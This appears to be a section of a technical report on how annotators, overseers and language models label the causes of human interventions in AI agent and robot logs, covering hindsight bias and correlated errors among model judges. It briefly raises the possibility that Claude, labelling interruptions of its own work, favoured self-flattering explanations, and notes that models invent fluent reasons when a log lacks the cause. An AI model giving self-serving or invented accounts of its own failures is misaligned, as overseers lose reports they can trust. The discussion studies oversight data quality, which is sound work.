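### Expert reviewers

Annotators of safety logs usually have more training than students. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm and wrote a second version of each that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

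The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. These are large effects for reviewers working in their own field, but they may not all be bias. A reviewer could reasonably take a permanent injury as a sign that the anaesthetist reacted more slowly than the description said. Baron and Hershey ruled out that explanation by giving participants all the relevant information, and found smaller effects.

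Another experiment is closer to cause labelling because its reviewers also wrote down what had gone wrong. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors of trainee doctors gave each of six invented cases a mark out of ten. In one case, the trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovered in one version and turned out to have a clot in the other. Cases that ended well averaged 6.26 and cases that ended badly averaged 5.25. The pass mark in the Netherlands, where the study took place, is 6, so a bad ending moved the average from a pass to a fail. Supervisors also made more negative comments after a bad ending (2.35 per case against 1.80).

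The trainee had overlooked the same alternative diagnosis in both versions. So the supervisors who saw the bad ending may have been right to mark the trainee down, and the good ending may have led the others to miss a real error. An experiment like this shows that the ending changes the judgement, but not which judgement is correct.

The effect also seems to depend on how clear the case is. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care*, a study of 191 doctors, a bad outcome lowered the ratings in three of the four cases. The exception was the case the researchers had written as an example of excellent care.

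### What an annotator of interventions knows

In these experiments, the researchers could add or leave out the sentence that gave participants the outcome. An annotator reading an intervention log always knows part of the outcome, since each record exists only because someone intervened.

Knowing that a human intervened can be enough to push annotators towards finding an error. In the earlier rush-hour example, a reviewer who works through the stops sees the 30 fast approaches that the overseer interrupted but not the other 170. The reviewer knows that the overseer stopped the robot and looks for an explanation. A slightly high speed then seems relevant, just as the officers' caution seemed relevant to students who knew that the British had won. The Who&When experts faced the same pressure because they had to blame an agent in every run.

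Annotators often see what happened next as well. Most interventions end harmlessly, which doesn't show whether the stop was needed, but an annotator who sees no hazard may conclude that the robot was never in danger. A precautionary stop resembles taking the sure $200, because the overseer accepts a small, certain delay to avoid a larger harm that might not happen. The participants thought less of the safe choice when they knew that the gamble would have paid off. Similarly, a reviewer who watches an empty pavement for ten seconds after the stop may conclude that the overseer was too cautious.

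If the stop comes too late and the robot hits someone, knowing the outcome probably biases labellers the other way, towards blaming a serious error by the robot or the overseer. Two recordings that are identical up to the stop could then get different labels.

In the gambling experiment, participants also learned what the other choice would have paid. Annotators of real-world logs never see what would have happened without the stop, so they have to imagine it after watching the actual ending.

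### Do full recordings skew the labels?

These pieces of evidence suggest the following argument:

1. Everyone who labels an intervention log knows that a human intervened in each case.
2. People who know that something happened give more weight to the earlier facts that fit it.
3. In a recording, the facts that fit an intervention are mostly things that the robot did.
4. So annotators will blame the robot for some stops that had another cause.
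5. Most recordings end harmlessly, and people who have seen a harmless ending think that harm was less likely than they would have thought beforehand.
6. So annotators will dismiss some sensible precautions as unnecessary.
7. Labels made from full recordings therefore overstate the robot's visible errors and understate precautions and hidden cues.

The relevance ratings directly support the second premise. Van Sassen and colleagues describe a closer test, in which Zwaan and colleagues had doctors review an ambiguous case. The doctors found twice as many errors when the patient's diagnosis proved wrong, although the diagnostic process was the same. The third premise is true of a robot with one camera that records no sound, but less true of a robot with microphones and a view in every direction.

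The weak point is that steps 4 and 6 can have opposite effects on the error count. Suppose the robot drifts towards the road, the overseer stops it and no car comes. Knowing about the stop makes the drift look like an error, but the empty road makes it look harmless, so the total number of errors could be too high or too low. The conclusion about precautions is safer, because both steps relabel them, some as errors at step 4 and others as "unnecessary" at step 6.

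For hidden cues, a serious objection to the argument is that the ending is informative. In the worked example, seeing the cyclist raised the probability of a hidden cue from 20% to 75%. A reviewer with the full recording would probably find more hidden cues of this kind than one whose clip stopped at the kerb. Both reviewers would still undercount cues that never come into view, such as a phone call or a cyclist who turns off before reaching the robot.

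The average effect is also modest. Suppose that, in a log of 1,000 stops, 600 were robot errors, 350 were precautions and 50 had hidden cues. If hindsight turns a tenth of the last two groups into "agent error", the error count rises to 640, which wouldn't change what most teams worked on first. If it turns three tenths of them, which is closer to the shift among the anaesthetists, the count rises to 720 and only 35 of the hidden cues are left. Labelling more cases wouldn't help, because these mistakes mostly push the same way, while random ones partly cancel out in a large log. Interventions are also unusual, and Fischhoff found that reporting an unlikely outcome raised people's estimates of its odds by a larger factor than reporting a likely one.

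A third option is to use purely descriptive labels, such as "Speed at the stop: 1.6 m/s", which stay the same whatever happened next. But if annotators choose which facts to write down, hindsight can still affect the choice. A checklist completed for every clip, covering the robot's speed, its distance from the kerb and anyone in view, leaves less room for this. Even then, knowing the outcome can change how annotators describe unclear images. According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website of the US government, radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret the same chest X-ray differently from those who don't.

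### Starting from a known failure

Researchers who study failure attribution usually tell annotators the outcome on purpose. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a tool-using agent on 203 tasks and counted a run as failed if its answer missed any item on a checklist of claims. Of the 100 failed runs, they removed 12 because the agent hadn't caused the failure or the log was empty. They labelled the remaining 88 themselves, using the missed claims as a guide to where things had gone wrong.

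Their definition of an error has two parts. The step must be wrong given the question and everything that came before it, and it must contribute to the failure without a later step correcting it. The first part is a fair standard because it depends only on what the agent could have known at the time, and they apply it with some care. If a search finds nothing, for example, they count the first attempt as reasonable exploration and only repeats of the same search as errors. The second part can be judged only by someone who knows how the run ended.

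Starting from the missed claim is sensible for debugging, because a developer wants to know which mistakes ruined the answer. It is also much quicker than checking every step for slips that may not have mattered.

Labels added by someone who knows the outcome are a poor way to judge an overseer. Suppose an agent takes a population figure from a respectable website, and the figure turns out to be ten years old. An annotator who knows that the answer was wrong can trace the failure to that step, but an overseer watching at the time would have seen an agent using a good source. Even though the step caused the failure, it doesn't follow that the overseer should have intervened there.

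Yeh and colleagues wanted to find the agent's errors, so it made sense for them to remove failures that the agent didn't cause. Doing this in an intervention log would have the same drawback as FLUID's excluded category, because stops like the one for the cyclist could disappear.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, now an old model, as an automated annotator to identify the agent and step responsible for the failures in Who&When, with and without the correct answer to the task. When GPT-4o had the answer, its labels matched the human labels more often in nine of twelve comparisons, less often in two and equally often in one, although the paper's text describes an improvement in every case. The largest gain was in identifying the responsible agent, where agreement with the human labels rose from 36% to 52%.

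This could mean that the answer helps a model find the true cause. But the human experts also knew that every run had failed, and a model with more information about how a run went wrong may simply reason more like they did. Because the experts labelled the runs in hindsight, agreement with their labels can't show whether hindsight made those labels better.

### What annotators can do about it

Asking people to ignore the outcome barely works, so most remedies involve withholding it. For classifying diagnostic mistakes, AHRQ PSNet advises against revealing whether the patient did well or badly.

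The simplest way to hide the outcome from someone reviewing an intervention log is to end each clip at the moment of takeover. People need time to react, so a visible trigger will normally appear in the clip before the button press. A harmless ending then can't sway the reviewer, but the reviewer also misses anything relevant that appears after the takeover, such as a cyclist riding into view. If the clip doesn't show why the person intervened, the reviewer should probably write "cannot tell".

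One method that Zhang and colleagues tried roughly resembles labelling without knowing the outcome. GPT-4o read each log one step at a time and judged whether the latest step contained an error, without seeing later steps. When it wasn't given the task's correct answer, it named the labelled agent in 26% of runs by automatically designed teams, against 51% when it read the whole log at once. It named the exact step slightly more often (15% against 14%). However, the method stopped at the first error it found, and the labels used for scoring came from people who had seen the whole run.

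A less strict version shows the reviewer the overseer's response and hides only the result. The response can still hint at the cause. If the overseer steers the robot to the left, the reviewer learns that the danger was probably on the right. The response and the result are hard to separate when the response is to halt and wait, because a long wait suggests that something is passing.

Neither kind of cut hides that somebody intervened. Hiding that requires a mix of clips with and without interventions, all cut at comparable moments. Suppose reviewers watch 30 fast approaches that ended in a stop and 30 that didn't, each cut 2 m before the kerb. If they say speed justified a stop in 60% of the first set and 55% of the second, speed can't explain why only the first set ended in stops. A reviewer who saw only the first set might have blamed speed for more than half of the stops.

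Mixing clips that contain a stop with clips that don't doubles the work, and the annotator now has to judge whether a stop was called for. Modgil's three annotators barely agreed on judgements of this kind. If half the clips contain a stop, annotators will also expect trouble much more often than an overseer who stops the robot 38 times in 1,000 approaches.

Labelling in two passes keeps more information. The annotator first watches the clip up to the takeover and labels it, and the software locks that label. The annotator then watches the rest and adds a second label, and the log keeps both. What the overseer could have foreseen belongs in the first pass, but the annotator can use the ending to label the trigger and judge whether the stop was necessary.

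Locking the first answer is important because people misremember their own judgements. Fischhoff describes a study in which students estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When later asked to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had for events they believed had happened. Two passes take more time, and the first answer may influence the second. Many of the students who rated medical decisions repeated an earlier answer when the same case came back with a different ending.

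In the last remedy, the annotator still sees the ending but has to name one other cause that would fit the recording before choosing a label. For the stop at the kerb, a reviewer who had written "too fast" might add "something behind the robot", and then think of asking the overseer. Arkes and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, found that neuropsychologists showed less hindsight bias if they had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis. Reflecting for longer may not be enough, since the supervisors in van Sassen and colleagues' study gave much the same marks after writing their feedback as before.

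Asking for many alternatives can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they found the task so hard. One or two are probably enough. Because they are guesses, they belong in a separate field where nobody will count them as causes.

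### An experiment on intervention logs

The human experiments above used students, doctors and members of the public, none of whom were labelling an AI agent's log. To measure how knowing the outcome affects cause labels, researchers could randomly assign annotators to see different amounts of the same recordings. This would be fairly easy in a simulator, where researchers could plant the triggers themselves, including sounds that only the overseer hears, and attach different endings to the same stop.

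| Group | Clip ends | Knows that the overseer stopped the robot? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the stop | No, because the clips are mixed with others in which nobody intervened | Hidden |
| 2 | At the stop | Yes | Hidden |
| 3 | Ten seconds later | Yes | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Ten seconds later | Yes | The robot hits someone despite the stop |

Everyone would answer the same question, "What, if anything, in this clip before the stop point would justify stopping the robot?" If group 2 blames the robot's motion more often than group 1, knowing about the intervention is enough to cause errors. Comparing groups 2 and 3 would measure the effect of a harmless ending, and comparing groups 3 and 4 would repeat the anaesthetists' experiment with robots. Annotators in groups 2 to 4 would then also choose a cause label, which the researchers could compare with the trigger they had planted.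 A fifth group would watch full recordings, in which the source of the hidden cue comes into view, to show how much useful evidence is lost when the clips are cut.

Each group would need about 385 independent labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of clips where annotators blame the robot. Labels from the same person, or for the same clip, aren't fully independent, so the real number would be higher. If 20 annotators per group each labelled 40 clips, each group would have 800 labels, which might well be enough.

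## Overseers, outside reviewers and language models as annotators

The annotators in that experiment would all be outside reviewers working from recordings. A company could also ask the overseer to label the cause, or have a language model label it from the log. These three kinds of annotator have different evidence about the same intervention, so they tend to make different mistakes.

### What each annotator knows

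Only the overseer heard the cyclist's bell, so nobody else has any evidence of it unless the cyclist later rides into view. But she has to remember it, and she may mix up the stops if she stopped the robot several times that morning.

An overseer may also have a stake in the answer. If her employer counts unnecessary stops, "I heard a cyclist" is a safer answer than "I wasn't paying attention and panicked". Companies that wrote their own causes for California's disengagement reports had a similar incentive. Bertram Malle's *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006) pooled 173 studies of the idea that people explain their own actions by circumstances and other people's by character. It found almost no such asymmetry on average, but did find one for bad events. An overseer's account therefore probably needs the most checking when the stop caused trouble.

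An outside reviewer usually has less at stake than the overseer and much more time. They can replay the clip, read the instructions the robot was following, and look up how often the overseer let it approach a kerb at the same speed, but they can't recover anything the recording left out.

A language model has the same limit, often to a greater degree, because many projects give it only the text of the log. A person who spent one minute on each of 500,000 interventions would need more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A model can finish far sooner and without fatigue. But when the log doesn't contain the cause of a stop, the model will still write a fluent reason unless its instructions let it decline to give one.

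### Asking the overseer with the recording

In *video-cued recall*, also called stimulated recall, a person watches a recording of their own work and reports what they were thinking at the time. Benjamin Bloom used an early version with sound recordings of university classes in the 1950s. For the overseer of a delivery robot, it could go like this:

1. On the day of the stop, an interviewer plays the clip from about 30 seconds before it, with sound if there is any.
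2. The clip ends when the overseer presses the button, so that the outcome can't colour the answer.
3. The interviewer asks an open question, such as "What were you noticing just then?", and doesn't suggest a cause.
4. The overseer separates what she remembers from what she is working out now from the video.
5. The interviewer asks whether anything that isn't on the recording mattered.
6. The interviewer saves her words as she said them, and an annotator assigns a category from the codebook later.

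Step 5 would catch the bell. Step 6 keeps her evidence separate from the label, so someone can relabel the stop if the codebook changes.

The case for asking on the same day is strong. *Forgetting near-accidents* (Chapman and Underwood, 2000) collected drivers' reports of near-accidents from more than 7,000 car journeys, and estimated that drivers no longer reported about 80% of these incidents after a delay of up to two weeks. Those drivers had to remember unaided that anything had happened, whereas an overseer can see from the log that she stopped the robot, though she has nothing to remind her of the bell.

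A recording helps with some of this. Bloom's students recalled about 95% of checkable events correctly when they heard the recording within two days, and did worse after longer delays. But he could check only what had happened in the classroom, because he had no record of the students' thoughts to compare with their accounts.

Cueing may help people least in recalling why they acted, which is what a cause label records. Van Gog, Paas and colleagues (2005), in *Uncovering the Problem-Solving Process*, had 26 people find faults in electrical circuits on a computer. When participants watched a replay of their own eye movements, mouse and keyboard actions, they gave more information about what they had done and how than when they relied on memory, but no more about why.

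Researchers also disagree about how much people invent. *The Validity of Verbal Protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) reports both forgetting and fabrication in accounts people gave after finishing a task. Guan, Lee and colleagues (2006) compared people's accounts of using a computer with eye-tracking records and found little fabrication. However, they were checking what people had looked at, which is easier to report than a reason.

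The camera angle could matter too. Michael Storms (1973), in *Videotape and the Attribution Process*, filmed conversations and showed some participants the view of themselves that an onlooker had. They explained their own behaviour more by their character and less by the situation than participants who hadn't seen themselves that way. The delivery robot's forward camera shows the overseer a view she never had, in which the kerb is close and coming up fast, and she might start to believe that she intervened because of the speed. Footage from a camera on her cap or jacket would be a better cue, and would probably have included the sound of the bell.

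### Whether overseers know their own reasons

A more basic objection, made in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), is that people may not know why they acted, even when asked immediately. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour by picking a plausible cause, citing experiments in which outsiders who had only read about the situation guessed the same reasons that the participants gave.

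If that were true of overseers, there would be little point in interviewing them, because an outside reviewer could invent an equally plausible reason at lower cost.

But those outsiders had a description that included what the participants could see. The reviewer of the stop at the kerb has no description of the bell, so even an overseer with no special insight into her own mind would know more than the reviewer about what was going on around her.

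Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked and when. People can usually report what they were attending to if asked during the task or straight afterwards. They do badly when asked about influences they never noticed, or when they have to produce a general explanation of their behaviour, as the shoppers had to.

For intervention logs, this suggests trusting an overseer's report of what she noticed more than her account of what influenced her. She can report hearing a bell because she noticed it, but "The speed had nothing to do with it" is a claim about cause and effect in her own mind, and she could be wrong. Asking "What did you notice just before you stopped it?" should therefore produce better evidence than Tesla's "Why did you intervene?".

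How the interviewer asks also matters. In an earlier experiment, researchers secretly swapped the photograph a participant had chosen for one they had rejected, then asked them to explain the choice. Participants missed about 80% of the swaps and explained choices they had never made. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated this but first had a trained interviewer help participants describe how they had chosen. Those participants caught 80% of the swaps. Few companies will have a trained interviewer for every stop, but they could use one for serious stops.

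### When the insider and the outsider label the same event

Having overseers and outside reviewers label the same interventions separately would show how well their labels agree, but few studies seem to have done this. Jiang and colleagues asked the overseers of their tunnel robot for their reasons, and Guo and colleagues asked their web users, but neither study had outsiders guess those reasons from the recording.

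A small check in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used both overseers and outside reviewers as annotators. Four staff members estimated how long the tasks in 26 of their own coding sessions would have taken without AI, and one estimated the same for eight sessions from the finished work alone. A language model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of theirs. However, the two kinds of annotator labelled different sessions, so their estimates can't be compared directly, and the check covered task length rather than the cause of interventions.

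The nearest match may be *Detection of Emotions during Learning with AutoTutor* (Graesser, McDaniel and colleagues, 2006), a study of 28 students using a computer tutor. Each student then watched video of their own face and screen and, at regular intervals, labelled how they had felt, with options such as boredom and confusion. Another student and two trained judges labelled the same video.

| Pair of annotators | Cohen's kappa |
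|---|---|
| The student and another student | 0.08 |
| The student and each trained judge | 0.14 and 0.16 |
| The two trained judges | 0.36 |

The trained judges agreed with each other more than either agreed with the person who had the feelings. Comparing only the judges would not have revealed this gap.

The students may have been wrong. They had no training, and people can easily forget how bored they were ten minutes ago. Reasons for pressing a stop button are probably also easier to name than degrees of boredom, so agreement on them could be much higher. Still, the study gives a reason not to treat agreement among outside reviewers as a measure of how well they know what the overseer was thinking.

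### Half a million interruptions, labelled by Claude

The largest published set of cause labels for real interventions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The overseers were people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the interventions were their interruptions of it. Claude, the model that runs the agent, analysed a sample of 500,000 interruptions along with the surrounding session and gave a reason for each. The researchers grouped similar reasons, merged some groups by hand and edited the group names.

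| Reason for the interruption, according to Claude | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To change the requirements mid-task | 5% |

These add up to 68%. Anthropic notes that the list isn't exhaustive, so nearly a third of the interruptions had another reason, or no reason that Claude could identify.

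The table is useful mainly for showing how often people stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. The last three rows, which make up almost a fifth of the total, describe users who were satisfied, wanted to do something themselves or had changed their minds.

The largest group, about 160,000 interruptions, is harder to use because it combines "missing technical context" with "corrections". The first means that the user knew something the agent didn't, which is a hidden cue, while the second suggests that the agent made an error. An engineer would respond to the first by getting the agent to ask more questions and to the second by fixing whatever it did badly, but there is no published figure for how the interruptions divide between the two.

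Users can also interrupt without giving a reason. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, give an example from a public collection of coding sessions. A user asked an agent to update a README file, which describes a project to its readers, and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and then repeated the original request word for word. The mismatch between the request and the agent's actions makes the reason fairly clear. An annotator has much less evidence when a user interrupts and leaves. Someone who has "received enough help to proceed" may look the same in a log as someone who has given up.

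Claude was also labelling interruptions of its own work. That doesn't show that the labels are biased, and a model might well judge its own work harshly. But "received enough help" is a favourable explanation for why a user left, and it would have been easy to compare Claude's labels with those from another company's model.

The main weakness is that Anthropic's staff couldn't check a sample of labels against the underlying sessions, which they couldn't read for privacy reasons. They let Claude give opt-out answers such as "not inferable", and checked its classifications against internal data where possible. The post describes the result of a check on a different label, which was whether a human was involved in an action the agent took. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement when there was none.

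Six months later, Anthropic published guidance on how to interpret groups of this kind in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). The guidance was for outside researchers who used Anthropic Insights, a tool that works in much the same way. Claude answers a question about each conversation in a sentence. Software converts the sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups the ones that are close together. Claude then names each group.

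Several of the warnings apply to reasons for interrupting. If a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. Two runs on the same data will produce different groups of different sizes. Each conversation goes into one group even if it covers several topics, so an interruption with two reasons would presumably lose one. The wording of the question also matters a lot. Anthropic removed one set of answers from the data it gave to researchers in Oxford because staff strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made the descriptions misleading.

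In a published manual check of this method, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their group. But the check covered only conversation topics, and the guidance warns against citing it for judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's emotions. Labelling a user's reason for interrupting is much closer to those judgements than to identifying a topic.

Corrections and missing context were probably a more common reason than slowness, since 32% and 17% are far apart. The order of the three smallest groups could easily change in a second run.

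### Testing the model against people first

Baumann and colleagues did the check that Anthropic's staff couldn't, though for a different label. Their collection holds almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to log their work with coding agents in public, so anyone can read the conversations.

They wanted to know how often users push back against what an agent has done. A model had to assign each message from a user to one of four categories:

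- *correction*, if the user supplies missing context, points out a mistake or changes the requirements
- *rejection*, if the user refuses or undoes the work without offering a specific fix
- *failure report*, if the user says that the result doesn't work
- *non-pushback*, for anything that simply moves the session forward

Before using a model, two of the researchers developed the codebook on ten messages and then labelled 90 more separately. They chose the same category for 80 of the 90 (kappa 0.83). When they only had to distinguish pushback from everything else, they agreed on 85 (kappa 0.89). They then resolved their disagreements by discussion, producing 100 agreed labels for testing models.

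These scores are much higher than those for the interruptions Modgil's annotators proposed, partly because these annotators could read the user's own words. The broad "correction" category must help too. It covers missing context, agent errors and changes of mind, so annotators never have to distinguish missing context from agent errors. Anthropic's largest group also combines those two.

The models did considerably worse than the people. The best one tested, GPT-5.4, matched 74% of the agreed labels. The researchers labelled the full collection with Qwen-3.5-9B, a smaller and much cheaper model, which matched 67%, or 79% when it only had to recognise pushback.

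Whether 79% accuracy is good enough depends on how the labels are used. Suppose the model is right 79% of the time whether or not a message is pushback. Its labels put pushback at about 46% of messages, so the true figure would be about 43%, which is a small difference. But when a label is rare, the same error rate can make most of the positive labels false. If 50 of the delivery robot's 1,000 stops involved a hidden cue, a model with this accuracy would find about 40 of them and wrongly flag about 200 other stops, so five out of six flags would be false. The company could use a sample of human labels to correct the total, but it still wouldn't know which 40 flags were right.

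Baumann and colleagues advise against taking the model's labels at face value, and say they use them mostly to help people find interesting sessions. *Why2Speak* also showed that a model can't make an unreliable set of categories reliable.

The pushback classification excluded interruptions, so its agreement figures cover only the messages people send after an agent has finished a turn and are not evidence about why people interrupt.

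The analysis of interruptions used simple counts from the log. One command, which an agent runs when it has finished planning and is ready to start work, makes up 0.1% of all the agents' actions but was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Evidently, users often stop an agent when they see its plan. The counts are decent evidence of what triggers an interruption, and they required no judgement by a model. But they don't show the user's reason, because a user might dislike the plan, or seeing it might have reminded them of something.

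### When three models agree

Many projects try to offset one model's errors by having several models vote. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReCast* to build a training set for failure attribution. They collected 1,496 failed runs by teams of AI agents and asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to name the step that caused each failure. No overseer had intervened in these runs.

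| Result of the vote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All valid answers named the same step | 766 | 51% |
| Two of the three models named the same step | 346 | 23% |
| No majority, so sent to manual review | 384 | 26% |

The vote could not resolve a quarter of the failures, which is a reason for caution about removing people from the process. The agreement on the others is too high to be luck, because failed runs had 26 steps on average and two models choosing at random would name the same step about 4% of the time.

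But models can also agree because they make the same mistake, so their votes are strong evidence only if their mistakes differ. The table below assumes three models that each choose among ten plausible steps and are right about 70% of the time. In the first column, the models make their mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the wrong steps. In the second, a fifth of the runs contain a misleading step that all three wrongly choose, and their other mistakes are independent.

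| | Independent mistakes | Some shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is right | 70% | 70% |
| All three agree | 34% | 74% |
| The answer is right when all three agree | 99.9% | 73% |

The shared mistakes make the models agree more than twice as often, but their agreement is much less informative. Someone who saw only the votes might think the second set of models was better.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found evidence that language models share errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The overlap was large even between models from different companies, and larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors. These were exam-style questions, so the rate may differ when models are asked to name a faulty step.

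A simpler reason to expect shared mistakes in cause labels is that all the models are given the same log. The record of the stop at the kerb includes the robot's speed but not the bell, so three models could easily all label the cause "too fast". Adding a fourth would only make the wrong label look more reliable.

Jin and colleagues define the cause as the earliest decisive error, but the three models labelled it from the log without rerunning anything. Their votes therefore show only which step appears decisive from the log.

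The manual review covered the cases where the models disagreed, so it can't uncover cases where all three chose the same wrong label. It would be worth having someone label a random 100 of the 766 unanimous cases without seeing the votes. If that person correctly rejected ten of the models' labels, the share of wrong labels among all 766 would probably be between 5% and 18%.

### Which annotator for which meaning of cause

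The four meanings of "cause" need different evidence, so a log may need more than one annotator.

| Meaning | Who should label it first | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The overseer, if the trigger may not be on the recording; otherwise an outside reviewer | Sensor data and the recording |
| Agent's error | An outside reviewer with the agent's inputs and instructions | A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first label |
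| Overseer's reason | The overseer, on the same day and with the recording | Anything the overseer said or typed at the time |
| Necessity | An outside reviewer, with a simulator if possible | The overseer's estimate of the risk when she acted |

The overseer is a poor judge of whether the robot made an error, because she may assume it heard the bell too. She may also want the robot to be at fault, since that would justify her stopping it. A reviewer can see from the log that the robot has no microphone and rule out an error.

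To judge whether an intervention was necessary, a reviewer can watch the recording to the end, measure distances and try several versions of the situation in a simulator, but only the overseer can say how risky it seemed when she acted.

Language models aren't the first choice in any row, mainly because a company with a few dozen stops doesn't need one, though a company with a hundred thousand has to use them. They work best when the overseer has already stated the reason and the model only has to sort it, as with "I heard a bike bell behind it". They can also make a first pass for agent errors, with people checking a random sample that includes cases where the models all agree. If the log contains only a speed, a distance and a silent picture, the most useful thing a model can do is mark the stop "cannot tell" and add it to the list of questions to ask the overseer before her shift ends.

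## Whether agreed labels are correct, and what wrong ones do to training

Ten outside reviewers could watch the silent recording of the stop at the kerb and all give it the same wrong label, "too fast".

Agreement scores can't measure whether a label is correct (its *validity*). Developers can try to estimate the correct labels from the pattern of disagreements, or compare the labels with evidence that the annotators didn't have.

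### Estimating true labels from several annotators

The standard way to estimate true labels when none are known comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) sought to estimate how often each person compiling patient records made mistakes, without knowing the patients' true responses.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the model in modern notation. Let $y$ be the true cause of an intervention, $\pi_k$ the share of interventions with cause $k$, and $\ell_m$ the label from annotator $m$. The probability of a particular set of labels is then

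$$P(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_M) = \sum_k \pi_k \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(\ell_m \mid y = k).$$

The terms $P(\ell_m \mid y = k)$ form annotator $m$'s *confusion matrix*, a table of how often that person writes each label for each true cause. An algorithm usually estimates everything as follows:

1. Take the majority label for each intervention as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses to estimate that annotator's error rates.
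3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each cause is for each intervention.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result can overrule a majority. Suppose there are two equally common causes, and two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose one, while an annotator who is right 95% of the time chooses the other. The probability that the lone annotator is right is

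$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.95}{0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.05} = 0.89.$$

Multiplying the annotators' probabilities together is correct only if their errors are independent, meaning that among interventions with the same true cause, one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. When annotators label from the same recording, their errors aren't independent.

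Suppose that 100 of 1,000 stops were prompted by a hidden cue, and four reviewers watch the same recordings. In 60 of the 100, the source of the cue comes into view afterwards, and all four label the stop correctly. In the other 40 it never appears, and all four write "robot's motion". Each reviewer therefore misses 40% of the hidden cues. If their errors were independent, all four would miss the same cue in only about three of the 100 stops ($0.4^4$, or 2.6%), but here they do so in 40. The model cannot represent these shared errors, so it treats the unanimous labels as almost certainly correct. It estimates that there are only 60 hidden cues and that the reviewers never miss one.

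Adding the overseer as a fifth annotator doesn't help. She labels all 100 correctly, but the four reviewers always agree with one another and she disagrees with them 40 times. The algorithm therefore estimates that she is the one making mistakes.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when two diagnostic tests share a weakness. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated results from four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, and fitted a model that assumed the tests' errors were independent. The model usually overestimated how many cases those two tests caught and underestimated how common the disease was, as in the example of the four reviewers.

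The most popular check for finding the related tests from the data alone identified the right pair 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the two unrelated tests 65% of the time. So a developer shouldn't expect to learn from the labels alone which annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

In a simulation, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, got substantially better estimates when they specified in the model which tests were related. A developer knows which reviewers used the same recording, but may not have enough data to use that fact. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) point out in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that each term added to the model is another unknown, and there may be no unique solution. Three annotators choosing between two labels can produce eight patterns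 of labels, whose shares must add up to one. That gives seven independent numbers, and the basic model already has seven unknowns.

### How much a vote is worth

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence shared errors leave. If $n$ annotators' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the group is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent annotators. When $\rho$ is 0, all of them count. When $\rho$ is 1, as it is for reviewers who make exactly the same mistakes, any number of them is worth one.

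Language models fall in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. Dawid and Skene's method and votes weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

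Better models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

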